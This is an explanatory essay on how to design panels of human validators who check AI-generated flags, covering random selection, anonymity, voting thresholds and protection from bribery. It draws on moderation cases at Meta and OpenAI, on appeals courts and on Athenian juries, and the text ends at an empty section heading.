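# Panels of human validators for AI-flagged cases: random selection, anonymity, voting thresholds and deadlock escalation

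## From an AI flag to a panel's decision

Organisations use AI systems to search through more material than any staff could read, looking for posts that break a platform's rules, chatbot conversations that may precede a crime, or scans that may show a tumour. A flag marks a case as a possible violation, danger or abnormality. Flags can be wrong, so before acting, an organisation may have people, called validators, vote on whether a flag is right. The validators for one case form a panel, drawn from the pool of everyone eligible. A panel upholds a flag if it decides the flag is right, and dismisses it if it decides the flag is wrong or unproven.

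Few researchers have tested complete panels on AI-flagged cases, with a set way of choosing members, a fixed number of votes and a rule for handling disagreement. Most of the evidence on the separate parts comes from other settings, such as juries, appeal courts, medical screening and online games. Social media moderation is closer, because reviewers there already check AI flags every day, though usually alone.

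### One post, 45 flags

Meta's automated systems flagged one Facebook post 45 times between June and September 2023, according to *Reporting on Pakistani Parliament Speech* (2024), a ruling by the Oversight Board, the outside body that reviews moderation decisions by Meta, Facebook's owner. A small Urdu-language news outlet in Pakistan had posted the video on 16 May. It showed a speech that a politician had given in parliament the day before. He described a supposed ancient Egyptian custom of sacrificing people to stop the Nile from flooding, and recalled having said that Pakistan would not heal until public officials, including military officials, were "hanged". He counted himself among the guilty.

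After the AI flags a case, validators receive a case file containing everything they can look at. In this case, how much the file included mattered a good deal. The caption repeated the line about hanging, which on its own reads like a call for violence. The full ten-minute video dealt with corruption, the treatment of the Baloch people and the power of the army.

The next step is to assign the case to a reviewer. According to Meta's *How review teams work*, each reviewer gets a queue of posts to judge individually, and harder cases go to teams with the right language and subject knowledge. Two of the 45 reports on the Pakistani post reached human reviewers. The first reviewer found no violation, but the second found that the post broke the rule against violence and incitement.

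The two reviewers reached opposite decisions while handling separate reports on the same post, not while working as a panel. Meta escalated the post because the outlet's account belonged to cross-check, a programme that marks posts from certain accounts for an additional review, and not because the reviewers disagreed. The post stayed online while it waited for that review. If the account had been outside the programme, Meta might well have removed the post after the second reviewer's decision.

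Escalation means passing a case to further validators or to a higher body. A case's default outcome is what happens to it if nobody reaches a decision. The Pakistani post was escalated to Meta's policy and subject-matter experts, who found no violation. Meta reasoned in *Reporting on Pakistani Parliament Speech* (2024) that the outlet was raising awareness of a politician's remarks, and that the remarks were probably hyperbole. Meta still thought the case hard enough to refer to the Board, which agreed with the experts on 4 April 2024, almost eleven months after the outlet posted the video.

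### Referrals to the police

AI companies put private conversations through a similar sequence, which can end in a report to the police. At OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, automated systems flag accounts and conversations, and trained reviewers then read them in context, according to *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). A reviewer can find a violation or a possible threat, ask for a more detailed review, or dismiss the flag as low risk. Cases with signs of serious real-world harm go to a deeper investigation that uses "structured criteria". OpenAI notifies the police when it sees an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others. It says its criteria are flexible because a user planning violence may never mention a target, a weapon or a date.

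On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 such referrals in the third quarter. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026), which quotes the announcement, points out that OpenAI did not say which places the referrals concerned or what came of them, that it published no count for earlier quarters, and that outsiders cannot verify the total. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, also notes the missing baseline. Outsiders cannot work out an error rate from the figure because they don't know how many flags the reviewers dismissed or how many referrals concerned a real danger. OpenAI has promised a first safety report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026.

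Some referrals seem to have involved a real danger. OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026), an AI-generated summary, reports that a man typed out plans to kill his former girlfriend, OpenAI alerted the FBI, and police arrested him.

The best-documented decision not to refer a user to the police is OpenAI's in the Tumbler Ridge case. Over several days in June 2025, Jesse Van Rootselaar described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT. The Wall Street Journal later reported that about a dozen OpenAI employees discussed whether to alert the Canadian police. OpenAI banned the account but did not alert them. Narcity's *Ottawa to wait for OpenAI info on Tumbler Ridge* reports that on 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, who had got around the ban with a second account, shot eight people dead in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them children. MCAC's *RCMP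 confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026), a news report on a Maryland state website, includes OpenAI's confirmation that it considered alerting the authorities in 2025 and the Canadian police's confirmation that the company contacted them after the attack. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April. In September the province sued, and its attorney general said that OpenAI had refused to hand over the chat history, according to Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (2026).

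Accounts differ on who made the decision in June 2025. Fortune's *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town* (2026) reports that the dozen employees debated the matter and decided against a report, while The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* reports that management decided. Both were relaying the same Journal story. OpenAI has elsewhere described the reviewers of such conversations as "a small team trained on our usage policies", as quoted in Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*. In November 2026, Brian Fishman, an OpenAI policy head, reportedly told a British public inquiry that experts on the legal team make the judgment calls. This claim comes from HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry*, an aggregator's repost that gets the month of the shooting wrong, so it deserves some caution.

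OpenAI has made its rule for disclosing conversations public only in outline. The Decoder reports that a company spokesperson said the Tumbler Ridge shooter's 2025 conversations had not reached the level of a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". Canadian privacy law permits companies to disclose such information but does not require them to, according to Global News' *OpenAI’s handling of Tumbler Ridge shooter info opens regulation questions*. OpenAI's April description does not give the number of reviewers per case, a voting threshold (the number of votes needed to uphold a flag) or a procedure for disagreement among reviewers. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, complained after meeting the company that his government did not understand "the black box of their enforcement threshold".

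### Two kinds of error

A flag is well-founded if it is correct and unfounded if it is not. Upholding an unfounded flag is a wrongful uphold (a false positive), and dismissing a well-founded flag is a wrongful dismissal (a false negative). If the Oversight Board was right about the Pakistani speech, the second reviewer voted for a wrongful uphold.

Reviewers' errors can be counted only against a fixed question. Whether Tumbler Ridge was a wrongful dismissal, for example, depends on what the reviewers had to decide. They upheld the flag as a breach of OpenAI's rules and banned the user, but the company concluded that the account did not show an imminent danger. The attack came eight months later. The reviewers may have applied their threshold badly, or they may have applied it correctly and the threshold was wrong. More or better validators would help only in the first case.

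How many errors of each kind to expect depends on the validators and also on the base rate, the share of flags that are well-founded before anyone looks at them. Suppose that an AI system produces 1,000 flags, of which 300 are well-founded, and that a validator is right 90% of the time on either kind. (The figures are invented, to keep the arithmetic simple.) If one validator decides each case, the results are these:

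| | Upheld | Dismissed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-founded flags | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| Unfounded flags | 70 | 630 | 700 |
| All flags | 340 | 660 | 1,000 |

The validator is wrong in 10% of cases, yet 70 of the 340 upheld flags, about one in five, were wrongly upheld, because most of the 1,000 flags are unfounded. If only 30 of the 1,000 were well-founded, the same validator would uphold 27 of them along with 97 unfounded ones, and nearly four in five upheld flags would be mistakes.

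A better AI system can therefore improve the final decisions without any change in the people. In November 2026 OpenAI released a new classifier for images of child sexual abuse. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*, in the company's early internal tests it reduced the number of images needing review by 48% while finding roughly as many abusive ones, so a flagged image was about twice as likely to be abusive. A 48% cut in the running example would leave 520 flags, 300 of them still well-founded. The same validator would then uphold 270 well-founded flags and only 22 unfounded ones, down from 70.

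### Two votes out of three

The other way to reduce errors is to ask more people. Take three validators, A, B and C, each of whom does some particular thing with probability *p*. The thing might be voting to uphold, or making a mistake. Each either does it or does not, which leaves eight possible outcomes:

| A | B | C | Probability | At least two? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | *p*³ | yes |
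| yes | yes | no | *p*²(1 − *p*) | yes |
| yes | no | yes | *p*²(1 − *p*) | yes |
| no | yes | yes | *p*²(1 − *p*) | yes |
| yes | no | no | *p*(1 − *p*)² | no |
| no | yes | no | *p*(1 − *p*)² | no |
| no | no | yes | *p*(1 − *p*)² | no |
| no | no | no | (1 − *p*)³ | no |

Adding the four rows in which at least two say yes gives *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*), which simplifies to

3*p*² − 2*p*³.

If each validator errs 10% of the time, *p* is 0.1, and the chance that at least two of three err on the same case is 0.03 − 0.002 = 0.028. A majority vote of three is therefore wrong in 2.8% of cases, compared with 10% for a single validator. In the running example, this would reduce the 70 wrongful upholds to about 20.

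Majority voting makes a panel less accurate than its individual members when they are more often wrong than right. If each validator judges a type of case correctly only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time.

Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that the three validators are independent, meaning that among flags of the same kind, one validator's vote gives no clue to the others'. Reviewers who share a rulebook may not be independent. In another case, two Meta reviewers both found that a news post about the Taliban broke the rules, and the Oversight Board disagreed with both. Two independent reviewers, each with a 10% error rate, would both be wrong on one unfounded flag in a hundred. The Board suspected that both reviewers erred for the same reason, that reviewers did not understand how the ban on praising such groups fitted with the allowance for reporting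 on them. The Board noted that Meta could not explain the error because its moderators did not have to record reasons beyond classifying the violation.

### What several people are worth, and what they cost

Besides improving accuracy, a two-of-three panel is harder to bribe or frighten into a particular result, because anyone trying to do so has to win over two people instead of one. Governments have an interest in some of these decisions. Meta, for example, told the Board that it had restricted access within Pakistan to thousands of items that the country had reported as illegal. Those requests went to the company, not to individual reviewers, but a lone reviewer who lives under a government that arrests its critics has reason to be careful.

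Legitimacy is harder to assess. *Platforms on the hook* (Vargas Penagos, 2025), a legal study that opens with the Pakistani case, collects scholars' reasons for putting a human into an automated process, including correcting errors, supplying reasons that people can accept, respecting the dignity of those affected and making someone accountable. Adding more people does not strengthen all of these reasons. A user may more readily accept a decision on which two people out of three agreed, but accountability could weaken, since each of the three can shift responsibility to the others.

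One drawback of using a panel is delay. Meta took 18 months to reach a final decision on a Pakistani news documentary about child abuse, and by then the video had 21.8 million views. The Oversight Board expressed alarm at the delay. Few panels would be that slow, but when a flag concerns a planned attack, even the days spent finding a third validator could matter.

The labour that panels require is more predictable. According to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, the company sent 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child exploitation between January and June 2026. Having three validators review each one would take nearly 380,000 reviews, not counting any flags that reviewers dismissed. It would also triple the number of times someone has to look at such material, and Vargas Penagos cites research describing moderation of violent and sexual content as traumatic work.

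The loss of privacy varies more by setting. The Pakistani speech was public, so extra reviewers did not intrude on anyone's privacy. A ChatGPT conversation may contain things the user has told no other person, and many users were angry to learn that even one OpenAI employee might read theirs. OpenAI limits its reviewers' access and binds them to confidentiality, but with a panel of three, two more strangers would still read the conversation, even when the flag turns out to be unfounded.

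## Who sits on the panel: eligibility and random selection

### Defining the pool

An organisation that defines a pool of validators also decides who may see the cases. OpenAI seems unlikely to open its users' chats to many people beyond its own small staff, whereas a platform can invite ordinary users to judge a public post. If the case is a scan, everyone in the pool must be able to read scans.

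Ancient Athens chose its juries by lot from a broad pool. According to Aristotle's *Athenian Constitution*, anyone over thirty could serve unless he owed the state money or had lost his civil rights. A man who served while ineligible faced trial, and if the jurors convicted him, they also chose the penalty.

Aristotle mentions no test of ability, but one makes sense for AI flags because a majority vote does more harm than good once validators are wrong more often than right. An organisation can test applicants on old cases with known answers. If it uses 20 cases and sets the pass mark at 16, an applicant who judges 90% of cases correctly will pass 96% of the time, and one who judges 60% correctly will pass only 5% of the time. The mix of cases matters as much as the pass mark, because if 16 of the 20 flags were well-founded, someone who upheld them all without reading them would pass.

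### Experts and lay members

A very strict eligibility test would leave only specialists. Suppose a specialist gets 90% of some type of case right. Three lay members who are each right 80% of the time, and err independently, do almost as well by majority vote (89.6%). If they are right only 70% of the time, it takes nine of them to match the specialist. On a mammogram or a speech in Urdu, people without the training or the language may do no better than guessing, and then adding more of them doesn't help.

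Specialists also disagree with each other. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which three professional fact-checkers were unanimous on only half of the web addresses they assessed. Some of that disagreement probably comes from the kind of question being asked. A biopsy can confirm whether a scan shows a tumour, but whether a joke counts as harassment depends on a community's standards, which a specialist does not obviously know better than its members do.

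Lay members also far outnumber specialists, so a briber has more people to reach. They are less likely to share habits learned from the same training. It seems sensible to use specialists when the flag depends on a fact that most people can't see for themselves, and lay members when it depends on a shared norm.

### Conflicts of interest

Before the draw, the organisation removes anyone with a stake in the case, such as the person who wrote the post, the person who reported it, their friends and their competitors. It should also remove anyone who has already ruled on the same post, since that person has an earlier decision to defend.

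The rule can be too broad. If a platform excluded every Pakistani from the case about the speech in Pakistan's parliament, it would lose the people best able to tell a threat from a figure of speech.

Some conflicts of interest come to light only when a validator opens the case file, so validators also need a way to step aside after selection, as judges do through recusal. *Challenging the Randomness of Panel Assignment in the Federal Courts of Appeals* (Chilton and Levy, 2015) describes a court calendar on which one judge replaced another for a single case, presumably because of a recusal.

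### The Athenian lottery

Anytus, an Athenian commander on trial for losing Pylos, escaped conviction by bribing the jury. Aristotle names him as the first person to do so, and the jury selection procedure that Aristotle describes seems designed to prevent further bribery.

Each juror owned a boxwood ticket with his name and one of ten letters on it. When he came to court, he dropped it into the chest for his letter at his tribe's entrance. A servant shook the chests, and an archon, the magistrate in charge, pulled one ticket from each. The owner of that ticket hung the chest's other tickets on a bar. The archon chose him by lot as well, because a permanent ticket-hanger might have tampered with the results.

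The archon then drew brass dice, white to select jurors and black to reject them, with one white die for every five jurors needed. Athenians also used stone devices that dispensed black or white tokens for the same purpose. Cartwright's *Kleroteria* includes an example. Each selected juror next drew a counter marked with a court's letter and showed it to the archon. An attendant gave him a staff in that court's colour, so that he would be noticed if he entered a different court.

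One lottery chose who would serve, and a second chose which court each man would serve in. Both took place on the day of the hearing, so a briber could not know beforehand whom to approach.

A panel is easier to bribe once the briber knows who is on it. Suppose an organisation draws three validators from a pool of 1,000. Before the draw, someone would have to bribe 500 people to have an even chance of controlling two of the three votes. Once he knows the three names, he has to bribe only two. The organisation should therefore finish the case file first, draw the panel as late as it can, and ask for votes soon afterwards. American appeals courts, by contrast, often set their calendars six months or a year ahead, according to Chilton and Levy.

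### A draw that others can check

Athenians could watch the dice come out. Nobody can watch a computer shuffle names, but an organisation can let others repeat the shuffle afterwards. One way to do it is this:

1. Give every eligible validator a number, freeze the list, and publish a cryptographic hash of it. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and changing even one entry produces a different fingerprint.
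2. Choose a secret seed, the starting value from which the program will compute its choices, and publish the seed's hash too. The organisation can't swap the seed later without being caught.
3. Name a public number that does not exist yet, such as the result of next Friday's national lottery.
4. When that number comes out, combine it with the seed, the case number and each validator's number, and compute a hash of each combination. Sort the results. The three validators with the lowest values form the panel.
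5. Reveal the seed after the vote, so that an auditor with the list can run the same calculation and get the same three people.

The draw uses a public number because the organisation knows its own seed. Without the public number, staff could work out every panel in advance, then leak the names or open a case under whichever case number gave the panel they wanted.

The record also has to include every draw, even those the organisation cancelled. Suppose 40% of the pool would vote to uphold a flag and 60% to dismiss it. A fair draw of three gives a majority for upholding 35% of the time. Someone who wants the flag upheld and knows how people will vote can raise that to 73% by secretly drawing up to three panels and choosing which one to keep.

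An auditor also has to check that the numbers on the list belong to real, eligible people, because someone can rig even a fair draw by filling the list with invented accounts.

### Testing a long run of past draws

Even when a court publishes no seed, outsiders can look for signs that its panels were not random. American legal scholars had long assumed that the federal appeals courts draw their three-judge panels at random. Chilton and Levy tested this on 10,364 panels from the twelve regional courts, called circuits, between September 2008 and August 2013.

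Chilton and Levy counted the judges on each panel who were appointed by a Republican president, from none to three. They then had a computer create random panels from the same judges, giving each judge the same average share of sittings as in real life, and repeated this 100,000 times. In four circuits, the real counts differed from the simulated ones by an amount that would occur by chance less than one time in ten. The difference was largest in the Ninth Circuit, the busiest, which had 505 panels with no Republican appointees when the simulation predicted 442. Chilton and Levy calculate that four such results out of twelve would occur by chance less than 3% of the time.

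The strength of this evidence depends on what counts as a separate draw. Some courts keep the same three judges together for several days, so counting each day separately can make one chance result look like several. When Chilton and Levy removed repeat sittings within a week, 6,675 panels remained, and only the Second and Ninth Circuits still showed signs of non-random assignment. At the significance threshold they used, two or more of the twelve circuits would show such signs by chance about a third of the time, although the Ninth Circuit's result alone would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.01). They prefer their first count because keeping some panels together for longer may itself be a departure from randomness.

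Federal appeals courts may assign judges to panels non-randomly without anyone cheating, because they space out judges' sittings, work around holidays, and accommodate senior judges who volunteer extra days. Drawing on interviews with 35 judges and senior administrators in five circuits, Levy concluded that strictly random selection is "a myth", as quoted in the blog post *Are panels really random?* (2017). Levy also argues in *Panel Assignment in the Federal Courts of Appeals* that courts can have valid reasons to depart from random selection.

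Whoever schedules a panel can also influence its decisions. *How Fair Are Appellate Panel Selections*, an article by the law firm Wiggin and Dana, reports that Elbert Tuttle, chief judge of the Fifth Circuit, arranged panels in the 1960s so that each had at least two liberal judges, to make sure that the court enforced desegregation. Many people will sympathise with his aim, but a chief judge who opposed desegregation could have used the same method. Validators who vote from a screen are much easier to schedule than judges who have to share a courtroom, so an organisation that reviews AI flags has less excuse for departing from random selection.

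### People who decline

Some of the people drawn will be ill, busy or unwilling. Replacements come from the sorted list in order, so nobody has to choose them. The fourth name fills the first empty seat, and the fifth fills the next.

Refusals can still distort the panel if one side refuses more often. In the earlier pool, 40% would uphold a flag and 60% would dismiss it. If everyone in the first group accepts an invitation but only half of the second group does, people who would uphold make up 57% of those willing to serve, and a panel of three upholds the flag 61% of the time instead of 35%.

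Athens compelled men to serve as public arbitrators but relied on paid volunteers for its juries. According to Aristotle, a man who reached the age for serving as an arbitrator and failed to serve lost his civil rights, unless he held another office or was abroad. Aristotle also reports that some critics thought pay had made juries worse, because common people put themselves forward more readily than men of better position. One could equally say that without pay only the well-off could afford to sit.

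A company can pay validators, ask whether they are available before telling them what the case is about, and record every refusal, but it can't take away the civil rights of people who refuse. A validator who accepts and then finds a conflict of interest in the file can step aside and give the reason.

### Bribed members

Suppose a share *f* of a large pool is corrupt and votes as an outsider directs. The chance that corrupt members hold a majority on a randomly selected panel of three is 3*f*² − 2*f*³. If upholding a flag requires a unanimous vote, an outsider who wants it dismissed needs only one corrupt member, which has a chance of 1 − (1 − *f*)³. An outsider who wants an innocent person punished needs all three members to be corrupt, which has a chance of *f*³.

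| Corrupt share of the pool | Corrupt majority of three | At least one corrupt member | All three corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.7% | 14.3% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 2.8% | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 10.4% | 48.8% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 21.6% | 65.7% | 2.7% |

Unanimity makes it very hard to frame someone, and quite easy to let someone off.

The second column understates the danger, because a single corrupt member can get the wrong result if one honest member makes a mistake. In a pool where 10% of members are corrupt and the honest members err independently 10% of the time, each seat has a 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 probability of producing a wrong vote when the outsider wants the wrong answer. The panel then gets the case wrong 9.5% of the time, compared with 2.8% from either corruption or honest error alone.

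Repeated flags are another weak point. If each of the 45 flags on the Pakistani speech had gone to a new panel from a pool that was 10% corrupt, the chance that at least one panel had a corrupt majority would have been about 72%. A platform can prevent this by refusing to convene a second panel on the same post without new information.

All of this assumes that *f* is fixed, but if anyone can join the pool, an attacker can raise *f* by signing up more accounts. The player panels of the online shooter Counter-Strike were infiltrated. Waiting periods and the ability test slow an attacker down but don't stop a patient one, who can vote honestly until the case he cares about comes up.

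### The luck of the draw

Honest validators also disagree, and then the result depends on whom the lottery picks. If the pool splits 60 to 40 on a hard case, a panel of three follows the minority view 35% of the time. Adding two members reduces that only to 32%.

The effect on consistency is easier to see by imagining that two identical cases go to two different panels:

| Panel size | Pool split 60–40: panel follows the minority | Pool split 60–40: two panels disagree | Pool split 90–10: panel follows the minority | Pool split 90–10: two panels disagree |
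|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 48% | 10% | 18% |
| 3 | 35% | 46% | 2.8% | 5.4% |
| 5 | 32% | 43% | 0.9% | 1.7% |

A panel of three decides far more consistently than a single validator when nearly everyone in the pool already agrees. When the pool is closely split, a panel makes almost no difference, and two identical posts will get different decisions nearly half the time.

In the American asylum system, outcomes can depend heavily on who decides the case. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) analysed about 133,000 decisions by 884 asylum officers and 140,000 decisions by 225 immigration judges, along with two levels of appeal. In Miami, Colombian applicants had a 5% chance of asylum before one judge and an 88% chance before another in the same building. In one regional office, some officers granted asylum to none of their Chinese applicants, while others granted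 it in up to 68% of cases. Clerks assign the cases at random, so differences between the applicants are unlikely to explain gaps that wide. These officers and judges are trained professionals who sit alone, which suggests that expertise alone will not make decisions consistent.

Some of the variation follows the judges' backgrounds. *Asylum grant rates by judge's gender and previous work experience* (Pickens, 2019), a set of charts based on *Refugee Roulette*, shows that female judges granted asylum in 54% of cases and male judges in 37%. Judges who had worked for non-governmental organisations granted it more often, and those who came from government or the immigration authorities granted it less often. These simple comparisons can't separate the effect of a judge's gender from that of other factors, such as the city where the judge sits.

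Putting three judges on a panel does not remove such effects. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues describe legal scholar Richard Revesz's study of challenges to environmental rules in the D.C. Circuit. Judges were significantly more likely to vote against a rule when at least two of the panel's three judges were appointed by presidents whose party would probably dislike it. Harry Edwards, the court's chief judge when the dispute began, called Revesz's interpretations "bogus" and insisted that law and collegiality decide cases. Revesz published a rebuttal.

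People draw different lessons from this. In *Ending the Reign of Slot Machine Justice* (2000), Hasday argues that randomly drawn appeal panels may be efficient but are unfair because winning depends too much on luck. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues recommend better training and stronger appeals, but decline to recommend quotas for asylum adjudicators. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Repairing the U.S. asylum system*, the immigration law scholar Stephen Legomsky warned against drastic responses to their findings.

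Hasday is right that luck plays a big part, but removing random selection would not end disagreement within the pool. Someone would have to choose the panel instead, and when the pool is split 60–40, that person would be choosing the result.

### Lottery or quotas

A quota reserves seats for people with a given characteristic, such as language, region or group membership, and fills those seats by lot. Ancient Athens combined quotas with lotteries by drawing its jurors tribe by tribe.

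The case for quotas is that small random panels often leave out whole groups. In the dataset of rated comments Gordon and colleagues used, 74% of the raters were white, so three people drawn at random from a similar pool would all be white 41% of the time.

Gordon and colleagues tested what happens when someone chooses the mix deliberately. They trained an AI model to predict how each rater in the collection would judge a new comment. They asked 18 volunteer moderators from Discord and Reddit to fill the twelve seats of an imaginary jury by gender, race and political affiliation, and analysed 16 of the resulting juries. Compared with the raters as a whole, these juries had 2.9 times the share of non-white members and 31.5 times the share of non-binary members. Stanford HAI's *Who Decides?* (2022), the university's own account of the work, also gives the example of a parents' forum that reserves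 eight of its twelve jury seats for parents.

The program drew 100 juries to match each moderator's specification and took a typical verdict. On average, 13.6% of these toxicity verdicts on comments differed from those of a standard AI classifier. Pairs of raters disagreed 46.4% of the time about the comments where the verdicts differed, compared with 37.2% for the rest.

The 13.6% describes predicted opinions, since no actual jury met or voted. It probably also overstates the effect of jury composition. The standard classifier was worse at predicting ratings even when the mix of raters stayed the same, so some verdicts would have changed simply because the new model was more accurate. A cleaner test would compare the moderators' juries with randomly drawn ones under the same model.

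The same experiment gives a reason to be cautious about group quotas. On a scale from 0 to 4, the standard classifier's predictions of an individual's rating were off by 0.90 on average. The error fell to 0.81 for a model given only the person's group memberships, and to 0.61 for one also given the person's past ratings. Group membership accounted for less than a third of the improvement, so a person chosen for a seat reserved for a woman or a conservative may not think as the organisation expects.

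Whoever sets the quotas also gains power over the outcome. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that an operator could use their system to exclude a group on purpose or to seat racists, and they want organisations to publish the composition of their juries. They also suggest adapting the jury to the comment, for example by giving women six of the twelve seats when a tweet contains the tag #metoo. If the rule is public, the tweet's author can add or drop the tag to get a different jury.

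Quotas for ability are easier to defend, because a validator who cannot read the post cannot judge it, but they shrink the pool. Suppose 20 people in a pool of 1,000 read Urdu, and someone bribes ten of them. If all three seats on a panel require Urdu, the briber has a majority half the time. If the organisation draws all three members from the whole pool, the chance of a bribed majority is about 0.03%, but most panels won't understand the post. Reserving one seat for an Urdu reader and giving the other two members a good translation avoids both problems, as long as two votes out of three are enough to decide.

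## Anonymity and protection from pressure

A late, random draw protects validators only until somebody learns who they are. After that, anyone with a stake in the case can threaten, bribe or embarrass them. Because names leak, an organisation usually needs both to hide its validators' identities and to limit what pressure on them can achieve.

### Facebook's exposed moderators

In autumn 2016 a software bug made moderators' personal profiles appear in the notifications of Facebook groups, including some whose administrators apparently had ties to Islamic State or Hezbollah. Fortune (2017), citing a Guardian investigation, reports that the bug exposed more than 1,000 workers in 22 departments. According to Quartz, 40 of them worked in a Dublin office, removing terrorist material, and six of those were "high-priority" cases because possible terrorists had seen their details. International Business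 Times UK's *Facebook security breach saw personal details of $15-an-hour moderators exposed to Isis* reports that the people who saw the details were seven members of an Egypt-based group that supported Hamas and Islamic State.

One of the six, an Iraqi-born Irish citizen, quit his job, left Ireland and hid in eastern Europe for a few months, according to ITPro's *Facebook mistakenly reveals moderators to 'terrorists'*. Facebook took two weeks to fix the bug after discovering it. The bug also exposed old log entries, so moderators who had banned groups as early as August were at risk too.

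Facebook acknowledged the bug but disputed part of this account. It told the Associated Press that it had no evidence of threats against the moderators and had found no suspected Islamic State members among the people who viewed the profiles. Nobody reported an attack, so the known harm is fear, a lost job and some months in hiding.

One of the moderators complained that Facebook "should have let us use fake profiles". If moderators had worked from accounts without names, the same bug would have shown the groups only a meaningless label. It's safer to keep names out of the working system than to rely on that system never to display them.

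### Four kinds of concealment

Hiding validators' identities from the person they judge makes retaliation and bribery harder, since that person must first find out whom to threaten or bribe. It also stops a public campaign from targeting an individual validator, which may be why the Oversight Board does not say which members sat on a panel. However, the person judged cannot object to a validator who is a business rival or a former partner.

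Panels can also hide validators' identities from one another. Then a junior member can't defer to a senior one, friends can't agree their votes in advance, and someone who has taken a bribe doesn't know whom else to recruit. Members can still exchange written arguments under pseudonyms, though any discussion creates some pressure to conform. However, the panel loses what colleagues learn about each other by working together, which often includes who never reads the file.

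Hiding validators' identities from the organisation that runs the AI system protects them from pressure to change their verdicts. A platform may not want its validators to uphold flags against a large advertiser, for example. But somebody has to train validators, pay them and remove those who perform badly, so an outside body would have to hold their names and give the platform only pseudonyms and voting records. Pseudonyms give weak protection in small groups. If only 20 people in a pool of 1,000 read Urdu, a manager who sees a validator voting on Urdu posts knows it is one of those 20, and login times may then reveal which one.

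The organisation can also hide the identity of the person judged from the validators. A validator who doesn't know whose post she is reading can't favour a friend or worry about offending a powerful politician. But sometimes identity is part of the evidence. In the Pakistani case, it mattered that the account belonged to a news outlet. The organisation can often keep the relevant fact and drop the name, for example by describing the account as "a small news outlet". It then has to check for conflicts of interest itself, because a validator who doesn't know that a case involves her brother can't step aside from it.

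### Matching protections to pressures

Concealment does nothing about an employer who sets impossible targets, and little about a colleague at the next desk. Different sources of pressure need different protections:

| Source of pressure | Main protections | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Retaliation by the person judged | Pseudonymous audit records, with the names held elsewhere | Leaks, and small pools in which a pseudonym is easy to guess |
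| Bribery | Sealed votes | A bribe that depends on the panel's result |
| An employer who wants certain verdicts | Fixed terms, pay that does not depend on the verdict, protection from dismissal over a vote | Quieter rewards, such as better shifts |
| An employer's targets | Limits on workload | Higher costs and slower decisions |
| Colleagues | Votes that stay sealed until everyone has voted | Habits that colleagues share from training |
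| Public campaigns | Names withheld, at least until the anger has passed | Campaigns against the whole pool |

Sealed votes work against bribery because a briber wants proof that he got what he paid for. Suppose he pays one member of a panel of three to dismiss a flag, and the organisation announces only that the panel upheld it. He can't tell whether his validator cheated him or the other two outvoted her. If the organisation announces a vote of three to none, he knows that she voted to uphold the flag. The organisation should therefore publish the result without the count, and the voting software shouldn't give validators a receipt that proves how they voted.

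The briber can get around this by paying only if the panel dismisses the flag, but he then gets less for his money. If the flag is well-founded and the other two members each err independently 10% of the time, they split 18% of the time, and the bribed vote changes the result only in those cases.

Case quotas can do as much damage as bribes, even if nobody intends it. A validator who has to decide 200 cases in an eight-hour shift has 144 seconds for each. The video of the Pakistani speech lasted ten minutes, so she would have to judge it by its caption. Paying per case creates the same hurry, so hourly pay is safer. A bonus for voting with the majority is worse, because it rewards validators for guessing how their colleagues will vote.

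A fixed term means the organisation can't drop a validator after an unwelcome vote, and if the term is also non-renewable, she has no reason to vote in a way that would help her get reappointed. Protection from dismissal needs an exception for validators who are careless or corrupt. An organisation could allow dismissal for poor results on test cases with known answers, and leave the decision to someone outside the team whose AI system produced the flags.

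### Peru's faceless judges

In the early 1990s Peru was fighting two armed groups, the Shining Path and the Túpac Amaru Revolutionary Movement. An emergency law let military courts try civilians for treason, which in practice meant an aggravated form of terrorism. Another law kept the judges' identities secret and their rulings unsigned. The judges sat behind screens, and people called them "faceless".

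These courts sentenced Jaime Castillo Petruzzi and three other Chileans to life in prison. According to the Inter-American Court of Human Rights in *Case of Castillo Petruzzi et al. v. Peru* (1999), they had little chance to defend themselves. Their lawyers saw the case file very briefly on 6 January 1994, and the Peruvian court gave its first judgment the next day. The law did not let the lawyers question the police agents who had investigated the case.

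The Inter-American Court found that the trials violated the right to a competent, independent and impartial tribunal, mainly because the judges were soldiers. The armed forces were fighting the insurgents and also trying people accused of belonging to them. A government minister appointed the highest military judges, and those judges controlled their subordinates' promotions, rewards and assignments. The Court added that defendants could not assess the competence of judges whose identities they could not know, and that the law made this worse by forbidding the judges to recuse themselves.

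Because secrecy was an additional ground, the judgment does not settle whether anonymous civilian judges, with secure posts and a duty to step aside from conflicts, would have met the Court's standard. The Convention also binds states, not companies. The facts are still a warning for panel designers. Peru's secrecy protected judges from insurgents who might have killed them, but it did nothing to protect them from their own superiors. A platform would make the same mistake if it hid its validators from users but let managers see each person's votes.

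Peru's secrecy also hindered later investigation. In another case against the country, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights wanted to hear from a naval investigating judge. Peru replied in September 1999 that it could not summon him because his identity was secret and it had only a code number, BT-10003000. It made no difference to the defendant whether officials had kept no usable record of the judge's identity or did not want to look it up.

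### Anonymous juries and their verdicts

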